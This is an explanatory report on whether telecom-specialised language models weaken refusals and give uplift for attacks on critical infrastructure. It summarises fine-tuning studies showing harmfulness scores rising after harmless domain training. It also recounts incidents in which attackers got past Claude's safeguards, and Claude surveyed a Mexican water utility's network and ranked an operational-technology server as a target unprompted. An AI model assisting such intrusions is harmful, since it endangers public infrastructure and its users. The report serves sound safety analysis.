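# Domain-specialised language models and the risk of help with attacks on critical infrastructure

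## What are domain-specialised language models, and what counts as hazardous uplift?

A domain-specialised language model is a general language model that its developers have trained further on texts or questions from one technical field, such as medicine, law or telecommunications. The extra training teaches the model the field's vocabulary, standards and typical calculations, so that an engineer can ask it about a protocol or a fault log and get a usable answer. Several such fields deal with critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as communications, power, water and transport whose failure would seriously harm a society. Knowledge that helps an engineer maintain a network can also help someone attack it. The extra training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) found for telecom models.

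### From text predictor to assistant

A general assistant takes shape in stages, beginning with pre-training. A network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each token from those before it. Training lowers the quantity

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a predictor of text and nothing more. Maatouk, Chirino Ampudia and colleagues (2024), in *Tele-LLMs*, give a slightly comic example: prompted for a poem about telecommunications, the small model Gemma-2B produced two flat sentences about a telephone in a room.

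Instruction tuning turns the predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of questions x and desired answers y. This lowers −log P(y | x), so that a good answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. Developers usually include safety training in the same stage by adding harmful requests paired with refusals. A model refuses when it declines to help with a request it treats as harmful, and over-refuses when it declines a legitimate one, such as a request from a defender who has to understand an attack to stop it.

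Without those added pairs, instruction tuning does not teach a model to refuse. Djuhera and colleagues point out that Open-Instruct, a public collection of instruction data, has no explicit safety examples. A model tuned on it is chatty and obliging. *TelecomGPT* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) even lists "fewer refusals" among the benefits of instruction tuning. Refusal training also leaves the model's underlying knowledge largely intact. Researchers have traced much of the refusal behaviour to a direction in the model's internal activations, called the refusal direction, that separates harmful from harmless prompts and controls whether the model refuses. A change there can alter which prompts the model answers without altering its knowledge.

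### Adding a speciality

Supervised fine-tuning of a finished assistant on questions and answers from the field is the cheapest way to change its weights. Most practitioners do this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B and uses W + γAB in place of W, where γ is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about half a million at a rank (the width of A) of 64.

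Continual pre-training resumes next-token prediction on a large body of unlabelled text from the field. It normally starts from a base model without instruction tuning, which the developer must then add to get an assistant. Maatouk and colleagues assume that their starting models had already been trained on most public telecom text, so in their view continual pre-training mainly repeats that text and shifts the model's predictions towards telecoms. They updated all the weights because LoRA barely changed the training loss on Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

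A developer can also specialise a model without changing its weights, by supplying documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication*, a 2026 survey, describes TeleOracle, which adds retrieval from telecom standards to the small model Phi-2. TeleOracle reaches 81.2% accuracy and outperforms the much larger GPT-4o on telecom benchmarks. Adding tools turns the model into an agent, which repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Bose and Adyapak (2026) report in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* that agents already help operators sort faults, summarise logs and query operations and billing systems. They warn that access to such an agent's memory amounts to access to the network.

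### Telecommunications as the running case

Telecommunications is a convenient field to study because several teams have described their training data in detail and published their models' weights. Maatouk and colleagues released Tele-LLMs, a series of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The models have 1 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on about 2.7 billion tokens of telecommunications text. Web pages supply 1.55 billion of these tokens, research papers 1.08 billion and Wikipedia 26 million. Only 86 million, about 3%, come from the specifications of 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks. The team also mixed in 5% general text to keep the models from losing their other abilities.

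The gains were moderate. On Tele-Eval, the team's own set of 750,000 open-ended questions, telecom training raised Llama-3-8B's score from 24.6% to 29.6%. After instruction tuning on two public collections, Open-Instruct and Alpaca, the telecom version reached 34.5%, against 30.7% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. A general model of the same size could therefore already answer most of what the specialised one could. The scores warrant some caution because the same model, Mixtral, wrote the questions and graded the answers.

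The training plan for TelecomGPT was longer, with three stages: continual pre-training, instruction tuning, and "alignment tuning" on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Zou and colleagues collected 1.7 billion tokens, just over half of them from research papers, about 15% each from patents and from code, and 11% from 3GPP standards. Their best model, which they named TelecomGPT, was a Llama-3-8B that skipped continual pre-training, partly because they lacked hardware and partly because they could not tell whether Llama-3 had already been trained on the same documents. In safety research, "alignment" usually covers refusing harmful requests, but Zou and colleagues defined the preferred answer as one that is concise and accurate.

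Operators want such models for accuracy, cost and control. TelecomTV's *MWC26* reported in March 2026 that, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, only 16% of the industry's generative-AI deployments were in network operations. The GSMA says this is because general models do not understand telecom well enough, and it launched the Open Telco AI programme to supply better ones. Control matters because, as Maatouk and colleagues object, using a proprietary model may mean sending prompts and network data to its owner. An open-weight model can run on the operator's own machines. On cost, Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* reports that AT&T's use rose within a year from about 8 billion tokens a day to more than 45 billion, and that the company expects to send 25% to 40% of them through open models.

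The models of 2026 are larger and much more widely used. AT&T, the GSMA and several universities produced OTel, a family of 30 models for searching telecom documents and answering questions from them. *OTel* (Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the family more than 16 million times by May. Its successor, OTel 2.0, appeared in July. Powell's *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live*, written for the GSMA, describes it as Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, further trained on 400 billion telecom tokens. That is well over a hundred times as much text as was used to train Tele-LLMs. According to GSMA Intelligence, some of OTel 2.0's training text comes from standards bodies and some from AT&T. TelecomTV's *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* reports that by the autumn, six of the ten best models on the GSMA's benchmarks came from telecom companies, including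 China Telecom, SoftBank and Viettel.

A university group reached a comparable result with far fewer resources. In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with LoRA on 67,427 worked examples, half of them on 3GPP and other network standards. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question, a program marked each one right or wrong, and training made the right ones more likely. The model averaged 82.1% over seven telecom benchmarks, against 71.9% for GPT-5, 73.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that lead comes from training on problems like those in the benchmarks. The largest gain during reinforcement learning, from 42% to 75%, was on a benchmark for finding the cause of poor 5G throughput, and a tenth of the training examples pose that kind of problem. Still, a small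 model that anyone can download now matches or beats large commercial ones at a range of telecom tasks.

### Why equipment is different from office computers

Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, not the office systems that hold email, files and accounts. A typical component is the programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or breakers. In a waterworks, one controller may only read the level in a tank, start a pump when the level falls below a set value and stop it when the level reaches a higher one.

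Office networks look much alike from one company to the next, and an intruder there usually wants data, so copying or encrypting the files is enough. To cause physical damage on purpose, an intruder with access to a plant's controller must also understand the process: which stored value stands for which pump, what level is dangerous, how fast the tank fills, what the operators see on their screens, and which mechanical safeguards act regardless of the software. Much of this differs from plant to plant, and a good deal of it exists only in the plant's own drawings or its engineers' memory. Crude disruption requires less knowledge, because a company may halt production itself when it no longer trusts its computers.

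Telecommunications only partly fits this description. A mobile network is critical infrastructure, but it carries data rather than water or electricity, and the relevant knowledge is about public standards and how a particular operator's network is configured. Findings about telecom models therefore can't be applied to power or water systems without further argument.

### Uplift as a difference between two chances

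Operational uplift is the increase in a person's chance of carrying out an attack that comes from using a given model instead of the best alternative. For one person and one target,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative).

In an invented example, a novice has a 1% chance of disrupting some system using search engines and a general assistant, and a 3% chance using a specialised model. The uplift is two percentage points. An experienced engineer might go from 60% to 61%, an uplift of one point. The novice's chance has tripled while the engineer's has hardly changed, and there are far more novices. The resulting expected harm depends on how many people would try and how much damage a success would do. Uplift is hazardous when the attack would cause serious harm and the gain is more than trivial, though there is no natural threshold for what counts as trivial.

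Uplift depends heavily on the best alternative to the specialised model. The alternatives include manuals, published standards, colleagues, the general model it was built from, and other open-weight models already modified not to refuse requests. A telecom model that recites a 3GPP specification adds almost nothing, because 3GPP publishes it. But the strongest commercial models run on their providers' servers, where the provider can monitor use and close accounts, so an open-weight model with the same knowledge of telecom could be more useful to an attacker than a benchmark comparison suggests.

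The kind of help matters as much as the amount. Textbook knowledge is what any student of the field could look up, such as how a phone proves its identity to a network. Target-specific guidance applies that knowledge to one operator's equipment, software versions and settings, and includes corrections to the plan when something fails. An agent carries out steps itself, so the person using it may need little skill. Most telecom benchmarks, including Tele-Eval, test textbook knowledge. The throughput benchmark comes closer to testing target-specific guidance because the model must reason from the records of a particular simulated network, though its task is to repair a fault.

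Researchers can't measure uplift by having volunteers attack real power grids, so they use substitutes. A common one is the harmfulness score, which is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a judge model (a language model used to grade another model's answers) marks as unsafe. This score measures the model's willingness to help rather than uplift. If a model answers a request about sabotaging a mobile mast with obvious suggestions, the judge will probably mark the answer as unsafe even though it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

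### Knowing more and refusing less

Specialisation could therefore raise the risk by adding knowledge that improves a model's help, or by making the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues observed both changes in the same models, which answered more telecom questions correctly and also complied with more harmful requests. But a model can also lose its refusals while learning almost nothing, or, if it is well made, gain knowledge and keep refusing. Combining the two changes into one estimate of risk is a separate calculation that requires a measurement of each.

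The evidence that specialised models know more about attacks is weaker than benchmark scores suggest. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave eight models descriptions of six threats to 5G networks and asked them to sort each into standard categories such as spoofing, tampering or denial of service. Across 52 configurations, the models adapted to telecom or cybersecurity did not consistently outperform their general counterparts. The test covered only six threats, and classifying threats is a defensive task that differs from planning an attack. Still, the result suggests that a high score on telecom questions may not indicate skill in telecom security.

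Claims about refusal need the same care, because the industry uses "safety" to mean several different things. The safety data in OTel train a model to decline when the retrieved documents do not contain the answer, so that it does not make one up. Bariah's *Building Trust in Telecom AI* describes an event at a 2025 trade fair in Barcelona, where the GSMA and Khalifa University invited about 40 people to try to make TelecomGPT agree with false statements about telecom. Both efforts address a real problem, since engineers may misconfigure a live network if they are given bad advice. But a model could do well on both and still answer an attacker's questions accurately.

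## How have language models been used against infrastructure so far?

Two accounts from 2026 link language models to attempted attacks on industrial equipment. Early in the year, an intruder in a Mexican water utility's network used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, both general-purpose models, but failed to reach the utility's control systems. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers were targeting Siemens industrial controllers with AI-written scripts. Neither account reports physical damage or mentions a domain-specialised model.

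### The water utility in Monterrey

The utility provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, uncovered the campaign by recovering a large collection of the attackers' materials. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. Gambit counted 195 million identities and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data.

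Gambit brought in Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the utility. Dragos published its report on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Dragos' summary, *AI in the Breach*, describes an analysis of more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious scripts that the models had generated. Claude handled the planning, wrote the tools and revised them when something failed. The GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured Spanish text. The largest program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and the intruder used it as the main tool after the initial break-in.

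After breaking into the utility's office network in January, the intruder had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office systems and the equipment for water and drainage. The intruder had not set out to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology, and nobody had asked Claude to look for such a server. Claude nevertheless identified the server's purpose, ranked it as an important target and researched ways through it. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had entered the control systems. The intruder did take office data from the utility. SOCRadar, another security vendor, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records.

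A person ordered the survey, and Claude then recognised, unprompted, that one server mattered more than the other machines on the network. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that Claude attacked the server on instruction. Dragos's description of Claude as having found the server "independently" is therefore only partly right.

Dragos found no new industrial techniques in the intrusion. The methods were well known and publicly documented, and in its view the gain was speed, because Claude produced in hours tools that would traditionally take days or weeks. This is an experienced investigator's estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same network. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* also argues that far more intruders understand office computers than industrial ones, and that a model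 that points out the industrial server may lead the larger group to target it. Attempts would then become more common even if each one remained likely to fail.

Both AI companies say they identified and banned the accounts involved in the wider campaign, according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* (2026), which draws on Live Science's reporting. SC Media reports that Claude flagged some of the attackers' requests but that the attackers still got past its safeguards. In the Monterrey case, a commercial model with its safety training in place did most of the technical work, so the case is not an example of refusals lost through specialisation.

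Nearly all of this comes only from security vendors. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from an information-sharing body for water utilities, relies on Dragos and so doesn't independently confirm its findings. The accounts also differ on basic facts. Gambit counts nine government victims, while Dragos counts eleven plus the utility. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

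There are still reasons to take the Mexican case seriously. Investigators recovered the attackers' files. Check Point contrasts the case with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a disclosure that independent researchers disputed because Anthropic released no technical traces that others could check. Dragos has a commercial interest, since it sells monitoring for industrial networks and advises plants to do more of it. But it also says that it does not currently see AI disrupting infrastructure on its own, although claiming otherwise would better serve that interest.

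### The warning about Siemens controllers

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the August warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The NSA announced it on 19 August (NSA, 2026), and Paganini (2026) gives its number as AA26-231A. The warning mixes statements about what attackers are doing with judgements about why.

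The agencies state as fact that attackers are looking for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States and using AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers. The scripts can read and change a controller's stored data and its program. The agencies also say that attackers have both read and written to stored data. Attackers most often target the manufacturing, energy, water, chemical, food and commercial facilities sectors.

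The agencies are inferring the purpose when they "assess" that the activity is "likely" meant to build up capability and prepare for later disruption. They offer several possible explanations for the reading and writing, including reconnaissance and a test of the tools. They also list harms that unauthorised access could cause, from damaged equipment to injured staff, but report no case in which it has caused any of them.

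The agencies do not name the attackers or the model, say how many controllers the attackers reached, or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they give no figures. The source is a government rather than a vendor, which removes one reason for doubt, but outsiders have less evidence to examine than in the Monterrey case.

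A campaign against another manufacturer's controllers gives some idea of what attackers can do without a language model. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by the Russian security company's industrial team, summarises an earlier warning by US agencies about a group they link to Iran. Since at least March 2026, the group had copied project files from Rockwell Automation controllers and falsified the data on operators' screens. The summary mentions no AI. Existing methods were already good enough here to mislead the people running the equipment, so AI-written scripts could help attackers only by letting less skilled people do the same or skilled people do it faster.

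### Is process knowledge what attackers lack?

Help Net Security, drawing on the cases in Kaspersky's review, argues that destructive attacks have been rare because most attackers lack process knowledge, meaning an understanding of how a plant physically behaves. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will wreck the machine takes years of work in the industry, which few of the many people who want to destroy a plant have done. Kaspersky concludes that AI tools may soon supply the expertise that past saboteurs had and today's mass attackers lack.

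The best support comes from an attack on an Israeli food producer. The attackers destroyed the compressors in its refrigeration system by changing the settings, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky notes that the attackers understood industrial refrigeration well. A much older example is fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers discovered only this year. It subtly altered the results of software that simulates nuclear explosions, which its makers could hardly have done without knowing how nuclear weapons work. There are no reports of AI use in either case.

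Help Net Security's counterexample is weaker. Because of a programming error, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself before doing anything. Help Net Security attributes the difference between this and the ruined compressors to process knowledge. But Darktrace, the security company that analysed ZionSiphon, says it was meant to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure. Its developers apparently had some idea of what would be harmful. They lacked working code, which a general language model can already help with. Kaspersky itself blames carelessness and immaturity.

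The Monterrey case also supports the argument less well than Help Net Security suggests. Claude worked out that a server led towards the water system, but not how the water system itself behaved. Help Net Security treats these as the same kind of knowledge when it says that a model able to recognise an industrial server and explain its importance "supplies exactly the ingredient" that attackers have lacked. The intruder failed to get past an ordinary computer-security barrier, and so never reached the point where knowing how the water system behaved would have been useful. Laboratory tests are a better guide to whether a model has this process knowledge, because researchers can let it past that barrier.

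Other incidents required no process knowledge. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) covers 163 incidents that victims confirmed in the second quarter of the year. At Mackay Sugar in Australia, an intrusion into office systems stopped milling on 10 June, and the company did not have all three mills running again until 26 June. The lost production was a serious harm, even if no machines broke. At a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, ransomware (malware that typically locks files until the victim pays) forced operators to work manually for about 16 hours, though the city says the water stayed safe. Kaspersky mentions no use of AI in either incident.

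Weak defences also explain a good deal. Kaspersky says that the worst-hit organisations had neglected the security of their automation, mainly for economic reasons. Small water utilities have little money for security, and in 2023 a coalition of US states and water associations persuaded a federal appeals court to block mandatory cybersecurity audits. Kaspersky calls later incidents at American water utilities the "logical result". Its evidence does not support such a strong causal claim, but the general point is plausible. Protection can also stop an attack before the attacker's knowledge is tested. Swedish officials say that built-in safeguards stopped an attempted attack on a thermal power plant in 2025.

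Process knowledge seems to separate attackers who can deliberately break a plant from those who can only stop it, and it matters much less for getting in. The Siemens warning is consistent with this. If the agencies are right about the attackers' purpose, the attackers are reading data from controllers to learn how particular sites work, which they can't learn from public information and AI-written scripts.

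Kaspersky's prediction that models will fill the gap depends on its claim that public models accumulate expertise from the engineering problems that industrial companies increasingly give them. That expertise would reach an attacker only if a provider trained on its customers' conversations, and Kaspersky does not show that this happens. Specialising a model on a field's documents is a more direct way to give it expertise, though those documents rarely cover the details of a single plant.

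### Communications networks and specialised models

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described the misuse of Claude, again a general model, against telecommunications companies in Vietnam.

An incident on a Taiwanese railway gives a better idea of the knowledge such an attack takes, though Kaspersky's account of it mentions no AI. In April 2026 a student sent a false alarm over Taiwan High Speed Rail's radio network and stopped four trains for 48 minutes. He needed to understand a radio standard and to have settings specific to that operator, some of which an accomplice supplied. A telecom model trained on public standards could help with the standard, but it would not have the operator's settings unless someone had put them in its training data or prompt. The student did not need to know how to brake a train, because the emergency procedure stopped the trains. An attacker can thus cause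 a physical effect through a communications network without the process knowledge that an attack on a refrigeration plant requires.

The accounts of these attacks mention no domain-specialised model, but this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them. Investigators could identify Claude and GPT as models used in Mexico because they recovered the attackers' files. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 by monitoring its own service, and such monitoring can't detect an open-weight model running on an attacker's computer. Finished code seldom shows which model wrote it. Kaspersky reported in its review that modules used against Russian defence companies had features typical of language-model output. Those features may show that a model wrote the modules, but they don't identify the model.

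The significance of finding no cases depends on how likely investigators were to detect them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attackers had used specialised models in ten attacks, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of identifying the model in each, independently of the others. The probability of identifying none would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the chance were one in two, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so finding no cases would be strong evidence that there had not been ten such attacks. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but for models that run privately it is probably closer to one in ten.

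Another, simpler explanation for the lack of reported cases is that attackers may have little reason to look for a specialised model. The intruder in Monterrey used general commercial models for most of the intrusion and was then stopped by a barrier that knowledge of water systems would not have removed. Attackers could have more reason to look for one if they more often got past such barriers and then needed to know what to do with the equipment.

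## Does training on telecom data make a model refuse less?

In the most direct test, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on telecom questions and answers, and all three then complied with more harmful requests, including requests for help with attacking telecom networks. The increase is clear, but its size is uncertain. Two other telecom models complied with far more harmful requests, probably because their developers had left refusals out of the instruction tuning. Results from medicine, law and finance are more mixed.

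### Three chat models and three telecom datasets

Djuhera and colleagues started with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, all of which came with safety training. They fine-tuned each model separately on three public sets of telecom questions and answers: TSpecLLM (80 examples), TeleQnA (8,000) and TeleData (600,000). This produced nine specialised models. The questions cover standards, implementations and engineering practice, and look harmless. Training improved the models' telecom knowledge, as intended. Llama-3.1's score on TeleQnA's test questions, for example, rose from 42.3% to 67.8%.

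The team tested each model with harmful prompts before and after this training. Two existing prompt sets, DirectHarm and HexPhi, cover harmful requests in general. Telecom experts compiled a third set, TeleHarm, with 125 prompts specific to their field in five categories: the physical and radio layer, access and authentication, the core network and its signalling, infrastructure and the operator's support systems, and privacy and social engineering (deceiving people to obtain information or access). The judge model was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Its unsafe marks make up the harmfulness score.

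On TeleHarm, the score rose in all nine cases:

| Model | Before | After TSpecLLM (80 examples) | After TeleQnA (8,000) | After TeleData (600,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 14.0% | 10.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 26.0% |

Scores on the two general sets also rose, so they increased in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and prompt set. Llama-2 changed most, from 5% to 36.7% on DirectHarm after training on TeleData. The smallest rise was Llama-3.1's on HexPhi, from 7.9% to 10.7% after training on TSpecLLM. The abstract of a NeurIPS 2025 version of the study by Djuhera and colleagues reaches the same conclusion and mentions only established prompt sets, so the finding does not depend on TeleHarm.

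The most surprising result is that TSpecLLM's 80 examples produced between 46% and 64% of the rise that TeleData's 600,000 did, depending on the model. The team used 32 examples per weight update, so five passes through TSpecLLM amount to about a dozen updates, compared with at least 30,000 for TeleData. TSpecLLM also did as much damage as TeleQnA, or slightly more, although TeleQnA is a hundred times larger. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several other studies in which about 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. An engineer who tunes a model on a few dozen questions as a quick trial may therefore weaken its refusals.

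The experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the three datasets also differ in content and the team made only two training passes through TeleData. It also doesn't show which telecom requests the models became more likely to answer, because Djuhera and colleagues give only one TeleHarm total for each model. The breakdown matters because a model that helps people deceive a call centre poses a different problem from one that helps them attack the core network.

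### How much can 125 prompts show?

A different set of 125 prompts would have given somewhat different scores. If the TeleHarm prompts were a random sample of all such requests, a standard way to express this uncertainty would be the Wilson interval. For an observed share p of n prompts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 125, Llama-2's score of 28% after training on TeleData has an interval of about 21% to 36%, and Llama-3.1's score of 22% has one of about 16% to 30%. Before training, Llama-2's interval ran from about 1% to 7% and Llama-3.1's from about 3% to 11%. The intervals before and after training are far apart, so the rise is much too large to be an accident of which prompts the experts chose.

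The ranking of the models is uncertain. Llama-2 scored six points higher than Llama-3.1 after training on TeleData, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +17 points, assuming the two scores are independent. The models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals. Some of the smaller rises are also uncertain when considered individually. For example, the interval for Qwen-2's rise from 7% to 14.5% after TeleQnA starts at about zero.

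TeleHarm has 125 prompts, so every score should be a multiple of 0.8%, but only three of the twelve scores in the table above are. A score of 22%, for example, would mean 27.5 unsafe answers. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but Djuhera and colleagues do not describe any averaging. The intervals are still about right, because the nearest possible score is never more than 0.4 percentage points away.

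The paper also reports Llama-2's baseline scores on the general prompts inconsistently. In the main results, the original model scores 5% on DirectHarm and 2% on HexPhi, but in a smaller table about models with extra safety training, these values are swapped. If the smaller table is right, Llama-2's rise on HexPhi after TSpecLLM shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.3, while its rise on DirectHarm after TeleData grows from 31.7 to 34.7. The conclusion is the same either way, but the inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

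### Chance in training and in answering

The Wilson interval accounts only for the choice of prompts. Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples, and so does generating answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this chance affects the results in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed all safety questions. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful prompts.

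Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but scores varied considerably between runs that should have been equivalent. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes over the Dolly dataset scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Scores also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly. In one example, a model responded to a racist request with a rebuke on one attempt and complied on another.

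Djuhera and colleagues report a single score for each combination and no repeated training runs. A spread of nine points would exceed the six-point gap between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, but not the rises of 16.5 to 25.7 points that TeleData produced on TeleHarm. The spread could be larger or smaller in other models, since Fraser and colleagues did not test telecom data or the same chat models.

Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that the telecom experiment lacks. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with human-written answers, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase, and the content or format of the data must have mattered. The equivalent telecom control would train the same models for the same number of updates on harmless text from another field. Without that comparison, the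 results show that telecom data can weaken refusals, but not that it does so more than other data. The next section discusses why harmless data has this effect at all.

### The two models with almost no refusals

The highest scores come from two models that Djuhera and colleagues did not train themselves. Llama-3-8B-Tele-it and Gemma-2B-Tele-it belong to the Tele-LLMs series. On TeleHarm the telecom Llama scored 43.8% and the telecom Gemma 50%, against 6.5% and 5.5% for the original models. On the general prompts they did worse still:

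| Model | DirectHarm, original | DirectHarm, telecom version | HexPhi, original | HexPhi, telecom version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.2% | 78.2% | 6.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.8% | 77.7% | 3.0% | 88.5% |

The Tele-LLMs team started from base models, so there was no refusal training for continual pre-training on telecom text to destroy. The team then used instruction data without explicit safety examples. The telecom versions therefore differ from the original chat models in two ways: they have had more telecom text and less training in refusal.

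Separating the two influences takes four models. For the Llama, the TeleHarm scores of three of them exist:

| | Instruction tuning with refusals | Instruction tuning without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No added telecom text | 6.5% | nobody tested this |
| Added telecom text | 13.9% | 43.8% |

The 13.9% was measured after the team tried to repair the telecom model with further instruction tuning that included refusals. The missing comparison is a base Llama-3-8B given the same instruction tuning as the telecom version but none of the telecom text. If that model scored about 44%, the telecom text would have made no difference, whereas a score of 15% would make the text the main cause of the reduced refusals. The first outcome seems more likely, since a base model that has never seen a refusal has little reason to produce one. The remaining gap between 6.5% and 13.9% doesn't show whether the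 telecom text had an effect, because Meta's safety training differed from the repair.

In their abstract, Djuhera and colleagues attribute the problem "primarily" to the missing safety examples, which fits this reading. Elsewhere they write that telecom data "is shown to resurface harmful behavior" in these models, but their experiment cannot show this without the fourth model. They also write that harmfulness came "close to 90%", but this describes only one of the six scores. The cause makes little difference to a company that downloads one of these models, because the model will answer many harmful requests either way, but it matters to a developer deciding what to fix. If the missing refusals are to blame, the developer can keep the telecom text and only needs to include refusals in the instruction tuning.

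### Other harmless data, and a conflicting result

Training on data from other fields can also make a model refuse less. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were more likely to give harmful answers after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification, and code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the telecom study, after training on medical exam questions or on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. After training on OpenOrca, the model refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful prompts, depending on the prompt set.

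A larger experiment with the same Llama-3.1 model had quite different results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, which follows up the work on random variation, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen-3 models on five harmless datasets, with several settings for each, and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. Their main judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B, as in the telecom study. They then picked the version of each model that was most accurate at its task, which is reasonable because a developer would use that version. The original Llama-3.1 had a harmfulness score of 5.1%. It scored 6.9% after training on school mathematics, 3.6% after science questions, 6.5% after school science tests and 7.8% after reading comprehension.

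These changes are much smaller than the rise from 11.3% to 27% that TeleData caused in Llama-3.1 on DirectHarm. Telecom data may do more damage than school science, but the training settings and the prompts also differed, and either could account for the gap. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and fell afterwards. The telecom team made two passes through TeleData and five through the smaller sets, so it may have tested the TeleData models when they were close to their most harmful. But two passes through 600,000 examples involve far more updates than five through 8,000, and Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness in their models stayed high or kept rising.

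Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Qwen-3-4B's harmfulness score fell from 27% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. According to another study cited in *DataRx* (2026), well-meaning users are unlikely to produce harmful models by accident when they fine-tune for a specific task. The effect depends on the starting model, the data and the settings, so a developer has to test whether a specialised model still refuses harmful requests.

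### Medicine, law and finance

Models built for use in other professional fields, rather than for safety experiments, provide a further check. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for restoring safety on five such models. Three are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat for medicine, law and finance, and two are versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B for medicine and finance. Before the method was applied, all three Llama-2 models refused all 100 plain harmful prompts, while the medical Gemma answered 1% of them and the financial Gemma 21%.

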